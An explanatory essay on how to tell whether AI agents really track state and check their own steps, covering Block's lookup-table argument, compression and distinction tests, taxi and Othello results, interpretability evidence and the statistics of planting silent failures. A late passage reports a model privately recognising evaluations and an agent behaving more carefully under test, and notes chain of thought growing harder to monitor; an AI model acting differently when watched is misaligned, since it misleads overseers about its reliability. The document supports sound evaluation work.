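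### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) argues that outputs can never establish what method produced them. He imagines a machine built to hold a typed conversation for an hour. English has finitely many words, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour. A large team of programmers lists every one in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line.

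Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything by searching a list, but he holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, though that process needn't resemble a human one. In his view, Martians who behaved like people but processed information very differently could still be intelligent.

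The argument also applies to state tracking. Suppose a table lists every sequence of up to 100 swaps of five objects, with the final arrangement beside each. A machine that looked up its answers in this table would always be right within that limit, without ever working out how a single swap changes the arrangement.

Block also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is a brilliant player. Similarly, a judge that repeats the result of a test script gives verdicts as good as the script's, but they don't show that it can work out the state.

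### The size of the table and the meaning of tracking

Block considers the objection that his machine is impossible. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the list needs (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is, and that a counterexample only has to be conceivable to refute such a claim.

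Five places allow ten different swaps, so a table with an answer for every list of 100 swaps would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A program that stores the current arrangement needs only 120 × 10 = 1,200 entries, one for each combination of an arrangement and a swap, and it works for lists of any length. A model that is right about thousands of long lists drawn at random can't have memorised every possible list, so it must have some method that covers many lists at once. That method may still be a shortcut that fails on unusual lists.

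Block credits Daniel Dennett with a related proposal to define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This definition excludes the table, but Block answers that it also concedes his point, because it sets a condition on the process inside the machine. He adds that human thinking may only postpone such growth long enough to be useful, rather than avoid it.

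Another reply is that tracking is just having the right pattern of responses. Block attributes a view of this kind to Gilbert Ryle, who held that to call a glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, without naming a hidden cause. On this dispositional view, a system tracks five objects if it would give the right arrangement after any list of swaps, including lists that nobody ever tries. By this standard, the table tracks the objects for up to 100 swaps.

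Whether correct outputs count as "tracking" state matters little for step verification. A complete table of correct verdicts would be a perfect checker within its range, whether or not it "really" tracked anything. Block's argument therefore doesn't show that outputs are poor evidence of reliability. The practical difficulty is that the dispositional view concerns all possible cases, and a test samples only a few of them.

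### Telling states apart from the outside

A result from automata theory makes the dispositional view precise. A *deterministic finite automaton* is a finite set of states with rules for which actions are possible in each state and which state each action leads to. This one describes a basket with a lid and room for one candle. A dash marks an impossible action.

| State | Open | Close | Put | Take |
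|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, empty | open, empty | – | – | – |
| Closed, full | open, full | – | – | – |
| Open, empty | – | closed, empty | open, full | – |
| Open, full | – | closed, full | – | open, empty |

According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two histories lead to the same state of the smallest possible automaton exactly when they allow the same continuations. If a basket starts open and empty, "put, close" and "put, take, put, close" both leave it closed and full, so the same actions can follow either. "Close" alone leaves the basket closed and empty, so "open, take" is impossible after it but possible after "put, close".

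The only thing anyone can do with a closed basket is open it, so a model that no longer tracked the candle would still give the right next action whenever the lid was closed. A tester has to look two actions ahead to expose the mistake.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that testing only single next actions can be very misleading. In a version of Connect-4 with seven columns that each hold up to 1,000 discs, a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

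They therefore propose two tests based on the theorem. The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model correctly identifies the continuations that are valid after one but not the other. Both tests are necessary because a model can pass one and fail the other. A model that does not track the candle treats too many histories alike, so it passes the compression test and fails the distinction test. A model that treats every history as unique can fail the compression test and pass the distinction test.

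Both tests use only the model's outputs. Block's table would pass both up to its maximum length, so they test the pattern of responses but don't answer his question about the method that produces them.

### A taxi driver with the wrong map

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, based on real taxi journeys. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east", and the models never saw a map. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under simulated changes in traffic, and a third on random routes between the starting point and destination.

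All three models gave valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination.

| | Shortest routes | With simulated traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
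| Predicted next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression test | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction test (separating continuations found) | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
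| Valid routes, 50% chance | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The first two models looked excellent until they had to handle a detour. One reason may be that their training data rarely showed drivers leaving a sensible route. An agent trained mostly on successful runs could have a similar problem after a step fails.

The third model is harder to judge. The researchers drew the street map that best fitted its routes, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and had to pass over other streets. Random errors don't explain this, because correct routes with errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map. Yet the model handled detours almost perfectly. The compression test is strict. A pair of histories fails if the model accepts even one continuation after only one of them, and the model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives each step a probability of at least 1%. A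 low score therefore shows that the model is inconsistent, but not how often the inconsistency will lead to a wrong turn.

The same tests separated two Othello models that had looked alike on simpler measures. The model trained on artificial games did well and made almost no illegal moves after forced detours. The other, trained on championship games, usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board, and it broke down as soon as the detours began.

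Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues for both only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models reached 53%. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

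### What a model learns from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a model organises what it has learned around the true state. With their *inductive bias probe*, they give the model a small new task whose answers depend only on the state, then examine how it extends those answers to new cases.

In the basket example, a tester would randomly label each of the four states 0 or 1, train the model on a few labelled histories, and ask it to label others. The tester would repeat this with many random assignments. If the model groups histories by state, two histories that leave the basket closed and full should get the same label every time, and histories that lead to different states should often get different labels.

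One of their models learned to predict the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational forces acting on planets. If it had learned Newton's laws, it should then have predicted these forces easily, but its predictions were poor. The law of gravity they implied looked nothing like Newton's and changed depending on which solar systems were sampled.

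Their results on Othello and a simple grid-navigation task bear more directly on state tracking. The models tended to group histories by which next moves were legal rather than by the full state. A model that did this with the basket would treat the two closed states as one, since both allow only "open". It would lose track of the candle as soon as the lid closed, which is when an agent most needs to remember it.

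An advantage of this method over activation probes is that it depends only on whether two histories share a state. It gives the same result whether a model stores the Othello board as "black" and "white" or as "mine" and "yours", a difference that had made earlier probe results misleading. But it measures what the model learns from new examples, so a poor result might partly reflect the extra training. Vafa and colleagues did find that models with better results on this method also did better when trained for new tasks that depended on the state.

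### What evidence from inside adds

In the taxi experiment, outputs alone were enough to reveal the flaw. The evidence from inside the model was misleading, since a linear probe could recover the current intersection more than 90% of the time from models that failed when routes included a few detours. The earlier tests missed the flaw because they were too narrow and covered only one turn at a time, on routes like those in training.

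The boxes task is an example of the opposite kind. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found, by studying activations, that models suppress a removed object in every box. The researchers used this finding to predict three kinds of mistake, then wrote texts that caused the models to make them. Someone could have written the same texts without studying activations, since putting the same object in two boxes is a simple idea, but the standard test had been in use for about three years without these cases.

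Internal evidence can also show whether a model thinks it is being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from that description. They applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't write this down. If an agent checks its work more carefully when it recognises a test, its score will overstate its reliability in ordinary use, and its test answers won't show this.

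Training rewards these descriptions for allowing accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward them for being true, so they need independent confirmation, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sought with other methods. Probes, another internal method, can find information that the model never uses, as happened with the removal signal at the box number. Most detailed studies of state tracking also examined models far smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, and mostly tested them without written reasoning.

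Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work to research that can help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

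Lindsey also expects outputs to become less informative about a model's reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These changes make written reasoning weaker evidence of how a model reached a verdict, but a test that compares the verdict with the true outcome would still work even if the model wrote only "done" or "not done".

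### Designing a strong test

In one strong behavioural test of step verification, the tester chooses at random, before each step, whether to make it fail silently. A failed step should return the same message as a successful one but leave evidence that the agent could find by looking. If the tester picked the steps by hand, failures might cluster in places that an agent could learn to expect. With random choice, the failed steps resemble the others on average in everything except the outcome, so any reliable difference in the agent's verdicts must come from the outcome.

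Matched pairs make the comparison sharper. Suppose an agent submits the same invoice in two copies of a system. Both copies reply "request received", but only one changes the invoice's status to "submitted". The agent can look up the status in each copy. A pair counts as correct only if the agent accepts the successful run and rejects the failed one. An agent that always reports "done" gets no pairs right, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter of them right on average.

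This is the distinction test applied to a single step, and the compression test can be applied the same way. For example, the submission might work immediately in one run and after an error and a retry in another. The invoice ends up in the same state, so the checker should give the same verdict. If it rejects the second run because the log contains the word "error", it is basing its verdict on the run's history instead of the invoice's state.

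The test should also include conditions that the agent is unlikely to have met in training. The taxi results suggest interrupting a run partway through, for example by having another user change a record. Other conditions could include longer tasks, unfamiliar software and two files with the same name. Failures should be about as rare as in real work, because some models can recognise a test, and an agent that finds every second step sabotaged may start checking everything.

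### How many failures to plant

A checker has to catch 29 independent failures in a row before a tester can say with 95% confidence that its false accept rate is below 10%. For any number *n* of planted failures, all of them caught, the upper bound *f* on the rate is the value that gives such a run a 5% chance:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Failures planted, none missed | Upper bound on the false accept rate |
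|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 475 failures instead of 300.

Testers must show a lower false accept rate for longer plans. If retries are safe and each step succeeds 95% of the time, a false accept rate of about 10% gives a twenty-step plan a 90% chance of being entirely correct, but a 200-step plan needs a rate of about 1% for the same chance. To show a rate that low, the tester must plant about 300 failures and the model must catch them all, which takes about 6,000 steps if one step in twenty fails.

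The bound applies to the average over the kinds of failure in the test. If the 300 failures are spread evenly over ten kinds, each kind has only 30, and the bound for any one kind is 10%. Repeating the same case also adds less than the formula assumes, because a model may get it wrong every time. Presenting one failed file save 300 times mostly tests whether the checker can handle that save.

The tester also can't use the 300 failed saves the checker caught to estimate how often it will miss a payment sent to the wrong account. To extend the result to payments, the tester needs a reason to think that the checker handles both in the same way, for example by querying the stored record each time. The agent's log can show whether it made the query. The tester can then change the record and run the check again to find out whether the verdict depends on what the query returns.
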